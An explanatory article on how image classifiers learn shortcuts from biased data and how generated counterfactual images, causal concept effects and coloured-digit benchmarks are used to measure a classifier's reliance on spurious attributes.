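# Using generated counterfactual images to reveal dataset bias in trained classifiers

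## How classifiers learn shortcuts, and what a counterfactual image shows

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, usually with a score for each label. Most are neural networks. A training procedure runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts its internal numbers, often many millions of them, until the right label tends to get the highest score. Nobody specifies which features the network should use. A network trained to label cows may respond to the animal's shape or to the grass under it, and if nearly every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, either feature usually leads to the right label.

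Counterfactual images can help show whether a classifier recognizes a cow by the animal itself or by the grass around it. A counterfactual image is a copy of an image, altered to test how the classifier's answer would change if something in the image were different. If the same cow appears on a beach, a classifier that depends on grass will probably change its answer. A second model, the generator, usually makes these copies because editing thousands of photographs by hand is impractical. The reliability of the test depends on whether the generator changed only what it was supposed to change.

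### Why training rewards shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between an attribute and the label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the intended task. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a classifier has learned to use. As a toy example, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures that followed the same pattern. When the researchers broke the link between shape and position, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes.

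At least three rules solve that training set. A classifier can use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Nothing in the data shows that the researchers intended shape. People have to judge which rule is the intended one, and in a field like radiology that takes expertise.

The standard way of testing a classifier can't show which of the three rules it has learned. Developers usually split one collection of pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so any spurious correlation in the first is also in the second, and all three rules score equally well on both. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from the hospitals it had learned from and surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had picked up signs of which hospital a scan came from, such as a metal token in the picture, and these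 helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that the same bias is often in the validation set, the pictures developers use to choose between versions of a model. Developers can therefore select for the shortcut without knowing it.

This explains why a shortcut can survive, but not why a network would learn it instead of the intended rule when both work. Part of the reason is that training scores only the network's answers. Under cross-entropy, the most common training objective, once a simple cue predicts the label, learning the intended rule as well can reduce the loss only slightly.

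*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) trained networks on pictures of simple objects in which colour, shape, scale and orientation each predicted the label perfectly, then tested them on pictures in which the cues pointed to different labels. The networks' answers agreed with colour almost 100% of the time. For two of the three network types, agreement with the other cues was 33.3%, which is chance with three labels. The third type, a ResNet, also used some of the other cues. When the researchers removed colour as a cue, scale became the dominant one.

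A classifier may rely on a cue even when another cue predicts the label better. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes how reliably a cue indicates the label from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment the intended cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal in the input was 64 times as strong. The networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Size had a similar effect in images, where a network favoured the colour of a large circle over that of a small square even when the square was the better predictor. Backgrounds take up many pixels, which may partly explain why classifiers rely on them so strongly.

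These were fairly small networks, but classifiers built on large models can also learn shortcuts. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) examined a classifier that separates photographs of freight cars from those of passenger cars, built on the large pretrained vision model DINOv3. The classifier used a view down a receding railway track as a cue, even though its accuracy was 96.4% when averaged over pictures with and without that cue in each class.

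### An uneven dataset is not proof of reliance

Dataset bias is the uneven spread of an attribute across the classes, and it can be measured by counting how often each attribute occurs with each label. These counts can't show which attributes a classifier uses as shortcuts. That depends on the classifier's reliance on each attribute, which is how much its output changes when that attribute changes and everything else stays fixed. *UNMASK* (2026), a paper on text classifiers, notes that many attributes may correlate with the label in the training data, but the trained model may exploit only some of them.

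The experiment with competing cues is an example. In the training data, shape predicted the label exactly as well as colour did, but two of the network types did not use shape at all. Someone who looked only at the data would have reported four equally serious biases.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) concluded that an age shortcut did not seem to be why a model that identifies skin conditions was much worse at spotting acne in older people. Two other findings had suggested a shortcut. The mean age of acne patients in the training data differed from that of all other patients by 18.6 years, and the model's internal state held a good deal of information about age. To test for a shortcut, the researchers trained versions of the model that held more or less information about age and checked whether the unfairness rose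 and fell with it. In chest X-ray data that they had deliberately skewed by age, it clearly did, with a rank correlation of 0.67 in absolute value. For acne, the correlation was 0.18 (p = 0.07).

That p-value does not rule out a weak effect. The test also measures something narrower than reliance, since a model could use age without changing the gap between age groups. Still, the size of the age gap in the data was a poor predictor of how the model used age.

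Auditors also have a practical reason to test the classifier directly. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), they usually have the trained network and some held-out images, but not the original training pipeline, and they often do not know which attribute to suspect.

### A zero labelled as a nine

The standard small-scale example of the problem uses MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. The original images are grey, and researchers add colour in various ways. *Right for the Right Concept* (Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting, 2021) used a version in which each digit has its own colour in the training set, so all the nines share one colour and all the zeros another. In the test set, the colours no longer match the digits. A simple network reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 23% on the test set.

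The drop shows that the network relied heavily on colour. With colours spread at random over ten digits, using colour alone would give about 10% accuracy, so 23% suggests that the network had also learned a little about shape.

Stammer and colleagues examined a zero that a trained network had labelled as a nine. The zero had the colour of the training nines. They applied Grad-CAM, a common method that draws a heatmap over a picture to mark the parts that contributed most to the network's answer. The heatmap highlighted the digit, but a network that recognised shapes perfectly would produce much the same heatmap. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a heatmap cannot separate them. Someone with only the network and this one mistake could not see what had gone wrong without already knowing how the training set matched colours to digits.

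A counterfactual image can test why the classifier labelled this zero a nine. It keeps every stroke of the zero but changes its colour to the one zeros had during training. If the label changes from nine to zero, the colour caused the mistake.

The same limitation appears in photographs. *Explaining in Style* (2021) notes that heatmaps explain attributes such as colour and size badly because these have no particular location, and that a heatmap can show where a change would matter but not what the change should be. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023) compares two face classifiers, one for big noses and one for pointy noses. Three heatmap methods marked the nose for both, although the two classifiers respond in opposite directions when the face changes.

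Heatmaps work well when the shortcut is a visible object in a separate part of the image. Delzer and Bender show a heatmap that clearly exposes a smile classifier's reliance on a watermark. Shortcuts that nobody suspects are harder to detect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained some models to depend on a planted signal, such as a hospital tag or a blurred background, and others that did not. Heatmaps could confirm a visible tag when the user knew to look for it, but they did poorly with blur and sometimes highlighted the planted signal in models that did not use it. The study did not include counterfactual images, so it does not show whether they would have done better.

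### Two ways to alter an image

Researchers make counterfactual images in two ways, which differ in what they fix beforehand.

An attribute edit changes an attribute chosen in advance to see how the classifier responds. For example, one can turn a red seven green, keep its shape, and check whether the classifier still labels it a seven. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) uses such edits on photographs of celebrities to test a classifier that labels faces as attractive or not. The edits revealed a bias connected with pale skin but none connected with wearing a necklace.

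A classifier-guided edit starts with a chosen answer and searches for a small change to the image that makes the classifier give that answer. For example, one can search for the smallest change that makes the classifier call a red seven a one, then check whether the stroke or the colour changed. In Delzer and Bender's smile example, one such search altered the mouth, which a smile detector should respond to. Another left the mouth alone and made the watermark bolder. They call the first result a true counterfactual and the second a false one, meaning that the classifier's answer changed but the image still belongs to its original class. False counterfactuals are the useful kind for finding bias.

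The attribute edit requires someone to choose an attribute to test, such as colour. It can show clearly whether the classifier relies on that attribute, but it can't reveal reliance on one that nobody listed. The classifier-guided edit can reveal an attribute nobody suspected, but someone then has to look at the edited image and work out what changed.

The search for a counterfactual image also has to avoid adversarial examples, which are images altered by a faint pattern of noise. The noise is often invisible to people but can change a neural network's answer. Because an adversarial example doesn't show whether the network uses colour or shape, the search usually runs through a generator, which keeps the result close to realistic images.

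### Counterfactuals in the causal sense

The word "counterfactual" has a stricter meaning in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation. There, a counterfactual requires a structural causal model, which consists of a list of variables, a description of which ones influence which, a function for each variable that computes its value from its causes, and random noise that represents everything left out.

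Parafita and Vitrià (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, explain counterfactuals with an example from Pearl. It is summer, it has not rained, the sprinkler was on, and the floor is slippery. Would the floor have been slippery if the sprinkler had been off? To answer, we first infer from the observations what was particular to that day (Pearl calls this abduction). We then switch the sprinkler off, regardless of why it was on (action), and work out what follows (prediction). Because it had not rained, the floor would have been dry and not slippery.

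An attribute edit resembles this procedure, but the two can differ in whether they also change what the attribute affects. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, consider a photograph of a woman and ask what she would look like if she were older. Age turns hair grey, so a causal counterfactual should let her hair change too, but it should not change her sex, even if most of the older people in the dataset are men. Testing for reliance as defined above requires a different picture, in which the face is older and the hair stays the same. Dash and colleagues argue for including the consequences. In their view, it makes little sense to ask how a patient's age affects the reading of a chest scan while pretending that organs do not change with age. Both pictures are legitimate. The one with changed hair shows the whole effect of ageing on the classifier's output, while the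 one with unchanged hair shows the classifier's response to a single visible feature. With a coloured digit, the two pictures are the same, because nothing else in the image depends on the colour.

The strict version also usually can't be determined from the available data. Pan and Bareinboim prove that images and their labels alone almost never determine the causal counterfactual, and that also knowing which attributes influence which is not enough. Methods that estimate it must add assumptions. Dash and colleagues, for example, take the causal diagram as given and estimate the functions from data.

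Classifier-guided edits are further from Pearl's notion because they start from the classifier's output rather than from a change to some cause. Parafita and Vitrià warn that features that play no part in the decision may change along with the one that does, so the viewer cannot tell which of them mattered. Such images are still called counterfactuals, although some researchers reject the name, according to the review *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023).

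### The models that draw the pictures

Nearly every generator produces an image from a list of numbers called a latent code. Editing an existing image involves finding a code that reproduces it, changing that code or the attributes supplied with it, and generating a new image. Four families of generators are relevant here.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that rebuilds the image from that code. Training keeps the codes close together, so a small change in the code produces a small change in the image. The codes are easy to work with, but the images the decoder produces tend to be blurry.

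A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. The generated images are sharp, but a plain GAN cannot find the code for a given photograph. Dash and colleagues added an encoder to do this. The rebuilt photographs were imperfect, so they compared each edited image with the rebuilt copy rather than the original.

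An invertible network, or normalizing flow, uses only reversible steps, so every image has exactly one code, and decoding it gives back exactly that image. The drawback is that the code has to be as long as the image.

A diffusion model is trained on pictures with random noise mixed in, and learns to predict that noise. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step. Its code is the starting noise, often together with a summary of the picture's content.

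Early work mostly used VAEs, GANs and flows, and Bender and colleagues describe a rapid shift since then to diffusion models and the closely related flow-matching models. Steering a search through all the denoising steps is slow. Bender and colleagues' 2026 method replaces the search with a single change to the summary of the image's content, and they report that it runs up to 2,000 times faster.

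Generators of every type also learn from images, often from the same biased dataset as the classifier. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, found that a VAE trained on coloured digits could not generate a green zero if every zero in its training data was red.

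## Coloured handwritten digits as a test with a known answer

A flaw in the generator can make a counterfactual image misleading even when the classifier has no fault. To test a method for making and interpreting such images, researchers need a classifier whose shortcut they already know. This is rarely possible with classifiers trained on natural photographs. If a method suggests that a face classifier relies on hair length, researchers can't check that against a known answer or count the shortcuts the method missed.

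Researchers therefore plant a bias, meaning they deliberately add a spurious correlation to a dataset. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Not to Learn*, planted theirs in well-balanced public datasets. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024), in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*, give another reason to plant a bias. When a classifier does badly on new natural images, the cause may be something other than a shortcut, such as a change in how common each class is. With a synthetic bias, experimenters can change only the spurious cue.

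Experimenters who plant a bias know it is in the data, but the classifier may not rely on it much. In one experiment in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a network trained in the standard way on 2,000 coloured digits scored 90.0% after the colours shifted, against 93.0% for a network given only grey digits. With 500 training images the gap was much wider, 69.0% against 82.0%. Experimenters therefore also have to confirm that the classifier learned the shortcut, which they can do with a few lines of code when the images are coloured digits.

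### Recipes for colouring the digits

All the recipes start from the greyscale images of MNIST, but they differ in how strongly colour correlates with the label, which part of the image is coloured, and how colour is handled at test time.

Kim and colleagues keep all ten classes and assign each digit a distinct mean colour. They paint each training digit with a colour drawn at random from a normal distribution around its mean. For each test image, they pick one of the ten mean colours at random, regardless of the digit, and then draw a colour around it in the same way. The variance of the distribution controls the strength of the bias, and they vary it from 0.02 to 0.05. At 0.02, the training images of a digit have similar colours, so colour predicts the label very well. At 0.05, the colours of different digits overlap more. Kim and colleagues also train and test a network on greyscale copies,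 which shows how well a network can classify the digits by shape alone.

Another common recipe, based on a 2019 paper by Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, uses two classes and two colours. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) gives the steps. Digits 0–4 are labelled 0 and digits 5–9 are labelled 1. The experimenters then flip a random 25% of the labels. They colour images with label 0 green and images with label 1 red, except for a random 10% of training images, which get the other colour. At test time 90% get the other colour, so a classifier that relies on colour is usually wrong.

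The flipped labels make colour a better predictor than shape. Shape now predicts the label 75% of the time and colour 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the chance that colour is right and shape wrong is proportional to 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, and the chance of the reverse is proportional to 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. Colour is three times as likely to be right, so even an ideal learner would follow it. A network that fails the test has therefore learned the more reliable cue in its training data, and its failure does not show that it prefers easy cues.

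Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, leave the labels unchanged. They colour 95% of the low digits and 5% of the high digits red, and the rest blue. Shape then always predicts the label correctly, while colour does so only 95% of the time, so a network that relies on colour is using the less accurate cue. In their test set, colour and label are unrelated.

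The colour can also go behind the digit. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) uses red and green backgrounds that agree with the label in 99% of training images. Colour and strokes then occupy mostly different pixels, so a heatmap might separate them. Lim and colleagues replace colour with a patch in the corner of the image, and vary its size from 1×1 to 7×7 pixels to control how easily a network can pick it up.

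Bassi and colleagues tied colour to digit in every training image and then used three test sets. A network trained in the standard way scored 100% on digits in their training colours, 16.93% on digits in colours it had never seen, and 0.18% on digits in colours that had belonged to other digits. Guessing would give about 10%, so the familiar colours misled the network in the last test. The shapes were still readable, since another network, trained on randomly coloured digits, scored 98.7% on both sets with changed colours.

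The table shows what a classifier would score under four of these recipes if it used one cue perfectly and ignored the other. The figures are calculated from the recipes, not measured.

| Recipe | Colour only, training | Colour only, test | Shape only, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten mean colours (Kim and colleagues) | high, falls as variance rises | about 10% | 100% |
| Two colours, 25% of labels flipped (*Shortcut Invariance*) | 90% | 10% | 75% |
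| Two colours, no flips (Lim and colleagues) | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Colour tied to digit, swapped at test (Bassi and colleagues) | 100% | 0% | 100% |

### A true counterfactual without a generator

A grey MNIST image is a grid of brightness values, *m*. To colour the strokes, a program multiplies each value by a colour *c*, a list of three numbers for red, green and blue. The coloured image is *x* = *m* · *c*. To find out what the classifier would have predicted if the digit had been green, the program multiplies the same *m* by green instead, which changes the colour of the strokes without moving them.

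This satisfies Pearl's strict definition of a counterfactual. The hard step is usually abduction, which means inferring from a picture everything that was particular to it. Here the experimenters have nothing to infer because they still have the grey original and wrote the colouring program themselves. In the ten-colour recipe, the random deviation from the mean colour is also particular to the image, so a strict counterfactual adds the same deviation to the new mean. Pan and Bareinboim proved that images and labels almost never determine the counterfactual, but here the experimenters can compute it because they also know the function that turns a colour into an image.

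Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that in the training set nearly all the threes were red and nearly all the sevens green. The program takes a red three from the test set and makes a green copy, and the classifier gives these probabilities:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
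| Green 3 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Difference | −0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.71 | +0.01 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.67 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

The probability of "three" falls by 0.71, and nearly all of that moves to "seven". Since only the colour changed, the whole drop measures the classifier's reliance on colour for this image and this pair of colours. A purple copy might give a different number, because no digit was purple in training. The remaining 0.21 probability of "three" suggests that the classifier still uses shape to some extent.

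Kim and colleagues did much the same to a whole test set, recolouring every digit around a single mean colour, such as the red of the training zeros. They then tabulated the true digits against the network's predictions. With standard training, the network's predictions clustered in a few columns, so they followed the colour whatever the digit was. Ones and threes shared some of this pattern because their training colours were similar shades of blue-green.

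The reverse edit keeps the colour and replaces the digit. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, build their measure of reliance on it. They split an input into an intended part *x* and a spurious part *y*, swap *x* for an unrelated *x̃*, and calculate

*C* = Cov( *f*(*x̃*, *y*), *g* ),

where *f* is the model's output and *g* is the label of the original image. Since *x̃* has nothing to do with *g*, any covariance must come through *y*. A model that ignores colour has *C* = 0.

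Researchers can also use program-made images to check a generator's output. If they ask the generator for a green copy of the same handwritten 3, they can compare its image with the program's, pixel by pixel. Any change to the strokes is an artefact of the generator or the search and does not show what the classifier relies on.

### When colour and digit always match

If every three in the training set is red, "a three has this shape" and "a three is red" fit the data equally well. Kehrenberg, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations*, point out that a model trained only to reduce its loss cannot distinguish the two. Even defining what the model should learn requires further information. Kehrenberg and colleagues use a second set of images in which colour and digit are unrelated, with labels for the colour but not for the digit. Bassi and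 colleagues use the network trained on randomly coloured digits as a teacher. Kim and colleagues specify that the network should not learn from colour.

Technical fixes made without such information can backfire. In *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) studied penalties that limit how much weight a model puts on its features. They showed that when a shortcut and an intended feature are perfectly correlated, a penalty that favours using few features may keep the shortcut and drop the intended feature.

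Colour and shape can be told apart if even a few images break the match between colour and digit. For two digits and two colours with correlation *α*, Bombari and Mondelli use 1 − *α*² to measure how much colour still varies once the digit is known. If colour matches the digit in 90% of images, *α* is 0.8 and the remaining variance is 0.36. At 99% it is about 0.04, and at 100% it is zero. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so a 99% match leaves about 600 exceptions.

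*Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) describes a two-colour version in which colour disagrees with the label for 10% of images in one part of the training set and 20% in another. A learner given this grouping can detect that colour's reliability varies while shape's does not. If there is only one rate and some labels are flipped, the training data favour colour over shape.

So in the fully correlated case, whether colour counts as a bias depends on what people want the classifier to do. A printing firm that wanted to sort digits by ink could train on the same images and labels and get the same classifier, and the recoloured three would produce the same two lists of probabilities. The firm would be pleased with the drop of 0.71 and would treat any reliance on shape as the fault. The counterfactual image measures reliance on colour equally well for the firm and for someone who wants to recognise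 digits, but it doesn't show whether that reliance is a mistake.

Hardly anyone would disagree about the intended task with digits, but other cases are less clear. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention that lipstick and gender are so closely linked in photographs that making a model ignore gender can make it ignore make-up as well. They think this is arguably right, but warn that other similar side effects may be harder to justify.

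### Why networks prefer the colour

Kim and colleagues suggested that a network would probably use colour because it is simple to extract. Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to define "simple" more precisely.

One answer is that colour accounts for more of the variation between images than shape does. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, measured this on two-colour digits in which colour matched the label 90% of the time. The difference between the average red and average green images explained 25.43% of the variance in the pixels, while the difference between the average low-digit and high-digit images explained 16.61%. The second figure probably overstates the role of shape, because low digits were mostly red and so their average image differs from that of high digits partly in colour. If shape made no difference to the averages,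 the figure would still be about 0.8² × 25.43%, or 16.3%.

Li and colleagues argue that networks first learn the features that explain the most variance, and in their experiments the network learned colour before digit shape. Adding random noise to the images strengthened this preference for colour, while updating the network on small batches of images weakened it. In explaining the effect of batch size, they assume that separate parts of the network handle colour and shape.

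Lim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using the neural tangent kernel, which describes how training on one image changes a network's output on another. The kernel splits the output into patterns, each with an eigenvalue *λ*. In the simplest setting, the error in a pattern is proportional to e^(−*ηλt*), where *η* is the learning rate and *t* is the training time. If colour had twice the eigenvalue of shape, the error for shape would be 10% of its starting value when the error for colour had fallen to 1%.

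Patterns that fit large clusters of similar training images have larger eigenvalues, and in a biased dataset the images in the largest clusters follow the shortcut. Lim and colleagues also show that these patterns keep more influence after training, provided the images within each cluster vary enough. The proofs cover only linear networks and idealised data, but experiments on photographs with ResNet-18, a standard image network, gave results consistent with them.

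Ordinary tuning can increase a model's reliance on a spurious feature such as colour. Bombari and Mondelli prove for linear regression, under certain conditions, that the model relies on the spurious feature when the penalty on large weights is set to give the best score on data like the training data. They also prove that a stronger penalty in this range would increase that reliance. Using colour improves the score as long as the test images have the same bias.

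How simple a feature is also depends on the other features available. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues in which each image had a digit on one side and a photograph on the other. Zeros appeared with cars and ones with trucks, so both halves predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks used only the digit, although networks trained on coloured MNIST favour colour over digit shape.

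### What a coloured digit leaves out

If a program confirms that a classifier relies heavily on colour and a method for finding bias reports nothing, the method has failed an easy test. Success is harder to interpret, because colour in these datasets is a single attribute that covers the whole digit or background, and the person running the test knows to look for it. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* classes coloured digits among the tractable cases, in which the spurious signal has few dimensions and shifts strongly between training and test. Subtle shifts spread over many dimensions are harder. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) describes networks that use a few coarse patterns in textured images even though the fine detail predicts the label better. A viewer might struggle to notice or name such a cue.

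Critics have made a similar complaint about a method for removing gender bias from a text classifier. The method's developers had tested it on a task so easy that deleting gendered words worked about as well.

The colour in the MNIST digits was added by software, so software can separate it from their shape. Turning the digits grey removes the bias and almost nothing else. Kim and colleagues tried the same remedy on photographs, after training a network on bright dogs and dark cats. The network scored 75.0% on dark dogs and bright cats. The planted cue was partly brightness, which greyscale images keep, and using them raised the score to only 83.7%. A training method designed to remove colour information reached 90.3%.

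Kim and colleagues also trained networks to recognise gender from faces, using sets in which, for example, the women were young and the men older. Their method helped much less here, and they suspect this is because age and gender are not independent in the way that colour and digit are. No short program can make a photographed face twenty years older without changing anything else, so a test on faces needs a generator, and there is no exact image to compare its output with.

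## Changing a chosen attribute and measuring the response

The difference between the classifier's scores for an image and its edited copy, such as the recoloured three, measures how much the classifier relies on the changed attribute for that one image. When a generator makes the copy, any error in the edit also affects the measurement.

### The causal concept effect

Any one image may be unusual. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, average the difference over many images. For a concept *C* that is either present (1) or absent (0), they define

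CaCE = E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 1) ] − E[ *f*(*I*) | do(*C* = 0) ],

where *I* is an image, *f*(*I*) is the classifier's output and E means the average. The do-operator is Pearl's notation. It means that someone sets *C* to the given value in every image, whatever value it had before, and leaves the other concepts alone. In a drug trial, the same quantity is the average effect of the treatment.

Without the do-operator, the formula compares existing images that have the concept with existing images that lack it. Goyal and colleagues give the example of street photographs in which cars and bicycles tend to appear together. A bicycle classifier will give higher scores to the pictures with cars because more of them contain bicycles. This happens even if the classifier doesn't rely on cars, in which case editing them out would leave its scores almost unchanged.

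The two formulas, the plain difference and the causal effect, were tested on images of a single red or green bar, which the classifier had to label horizontal or vertical. A program could repaint the bar. In one dataset, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and a classifier gets every orientation right and ignores colour. Its average score for "horizontal" is 0.9 on red bars and 0.1 on green ones, so the plain difference is 0.8. If the program paints every bar red and then every bar green, half the bars are horizontal both times, so both averages are 0.5 and the causal effect is zero.

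Colour had no effect on the output of the network that Goyal and colleagues trained on this dataset, once it had enough training data. Yet TCAV, a well-known method for scoring concepts, gave colour its maximum score of 1.0. TCAV finds a direction in the network's activations that separates images with the concept from images without it, then counts how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a class. When most red bars are horizontal, the direction for "red" may largely be the direction for "horizontal", and Goyal and colleagues suspect that this correlation explains the high score. TCAV also doesn't measure how much the class score would rise.

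When they raised the bias to 99% and 1%, the network did use colour, with a true effect of 0.58 out of a possible 1. The plain difference was 1.00, but with a dataset this skewed it is close to its maximum whatever the classifier relies on. By the calculation above, a classifier that ignored colour would have scored 0.98.

### Two estimates from a generator

Goyal and colleagues then tried to estimate the effect without a repainting program. They trained a conditional variational autoencoder, which takes the image, the class label and the concept label as inputs. Ideally, the concept label then controls the colour, and the latent code holds everything else.

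The first estimate uses only the decoder and no real images. The decoder generates two images from the same random latent code, one with the concept present and one with it absent, while the class label stays the same. The classifier scores both images, and the estimate is the average difference between the two scores over many codes.

The second estimate starts from a real image. The encoder infers its latent code, and the decoder produces a new image from that code with the concept flipped. The estimate then compares the classifier's scores for the new and original images.

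| Images and bias | True effect | Decoded pairs | Flipped real images | Plain difference | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Bars, 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bars, 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Digits, variance 0.02 | 0.094 | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.154 | 0.16 |
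| Digits, variance 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.061 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| Scenes, 60% / 40% | 0.13 | 0.154 | 0.078 | 0.23 | 0.723 |
| Scenes, 95% / 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.988 |
| Scenes, 99% / 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 | 0.841 | 1.000 |
| Scenes, 99% / 50% | 0.328 | 0.31 | 0.291 | 0.49 | 0.944 |

The percentages give how often the concept appears in each of the two classes. Decoded pairs came close to the true effect throughout.

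The digits follow Kim and colleagues' recipe with ten mean colours. The effects measured on them look small because Goyal and colleagues report the average absolute change in probability across all ten classes. The largest possible change moves all the probability from one digit to another. One class then loses 1, another gains 1 and the other eight don't change, so the average is 2/10, or 0.2. An effect of 0.094 is therefore nearly half the maximum. The red three in the invented example, whose probability of "three" fell by 0.71 when it turned green, would score 0.146.

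For the scenes, Goyal and colleagues pasted the same cut-out object, at the same size and place, into photographs of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse. With scenes that were easier to tell apart, the network did not rely on the object and the effect was zero. This may also be why a 60/40 bias produced an effect of 0.13 with the bathrooms and showers but none with the bars, whose orientation is easy to see. For the same skew in the data, how much a network relies on the biased attribute can depend on how hard the intended task is.

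On the digits, a large ResNet relied on colour more than two simpler networks did. When the generator was a VAE with a convolutional encoder, the kind designed for images, the estimates were 8–49% closer to the true effect than with a simpler VAE.

Flipping the concept in real images worked well on the digits and badly on most of the bars and scenes. The estimate was about half the true effect in several settings, and with bars at 99% and 50% it was 0.04 when the true effect was 0.39. Goyal and colleagues don't explain why. The encoder may store some of the colour in the latent code, so that flipping the concept input changes the image only partly.

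Someone who has only a classifier and a set of real images usually wants to know about those images, perhaps the ones the classifier got wrong. Decoded pairs don't help with this, because the generator made up the images in them. Flipping the attribute in the real images does help, but a user who got an estimate of 0.04 would have concluded that the classifier practically ignored colour. In the bar and scene experiments, this estimate never exceeded the true effect, so a high value was good evidence that the classifier relied on the attribute, while a low value was only weak evidence that it didn't. Without exact copies to compare with, the user can't tell how much of the effect the estimate has missed. Goyal and colleagues suggest two diagnostic tests that can expose a bad generator, though passing them doesn't prove that an estimate is right.

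The true effect is unknown for faces, so Goyal and colleagues used estimates from another image editor, StarGAN, as the reference. They trained classifiers to separate women from men after making blond hair more common among the women. When 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blond hair, the estimated effect was 0.523 from StarGAN, 0.513 from flipped real images and 0.585 from decoded pairs. The first two estimates are close, but both methods compare real photographs with generated copies, so they could share the same error.

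### Faces, and what changes along with the attribute

A generator does not need the attribute as an input. Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, trained an ordinary GAN on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes, and then looked for the attributes among its latent codes. For heavy makeup, they inferred 800 codes from photographs with it and 800 from photographs without it, and trained a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The attribute vector *d* is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Adding *d* to a code puts makeup on the generated face, and subtracting it removes makeup. They kept smiles equally common in both groups so that adding *d* would not also add a smile.

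Denton and colleagues used these vectors to test a classifier that detects smiles. They averaged *f*(*G*(*z* + *d*)) − *f*(*G*(*z*)), where *G* is the generator, *z* is a random code, and *d* is one of the vectors. This average is close to the decoded-pair estimate, since both images come from the generator. They also counted how often the label flipped for each vector.

The classifier's score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. It changed more for faces that initially scored between 0.3 and 0.7, so an average over all faces can understate how easily the labels of these uncertain cases flip. Edits to age, hair colour, stubble and makeup all flipped some labels, although the mouths looked almost unchanged.

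The classifier's ordinary error rates were already consistent with makeup pushing it towards "smiling". It labelled 19.0% of unsmiling faces with heavy makeup as smiling, compared with 12.3% of those without, and it missed 4.1% of the smiles with makeup, compared with 9.8% of those without. But these rates compare different people, who differ in more than makeup.

The attribute edit was meant to remove that problem but only partly did. Moving along the makeup vector sometimes also changed hair length, or added or removed a beard, because these features are strongly correlated with makeup in the photographs. Denton and colleagues therefore allow that when the classifier's response is large, it may be responding to makeup or to something else that changed with it. They propose asking people which attributes seem to change in the edited images, but leave that study to future work.

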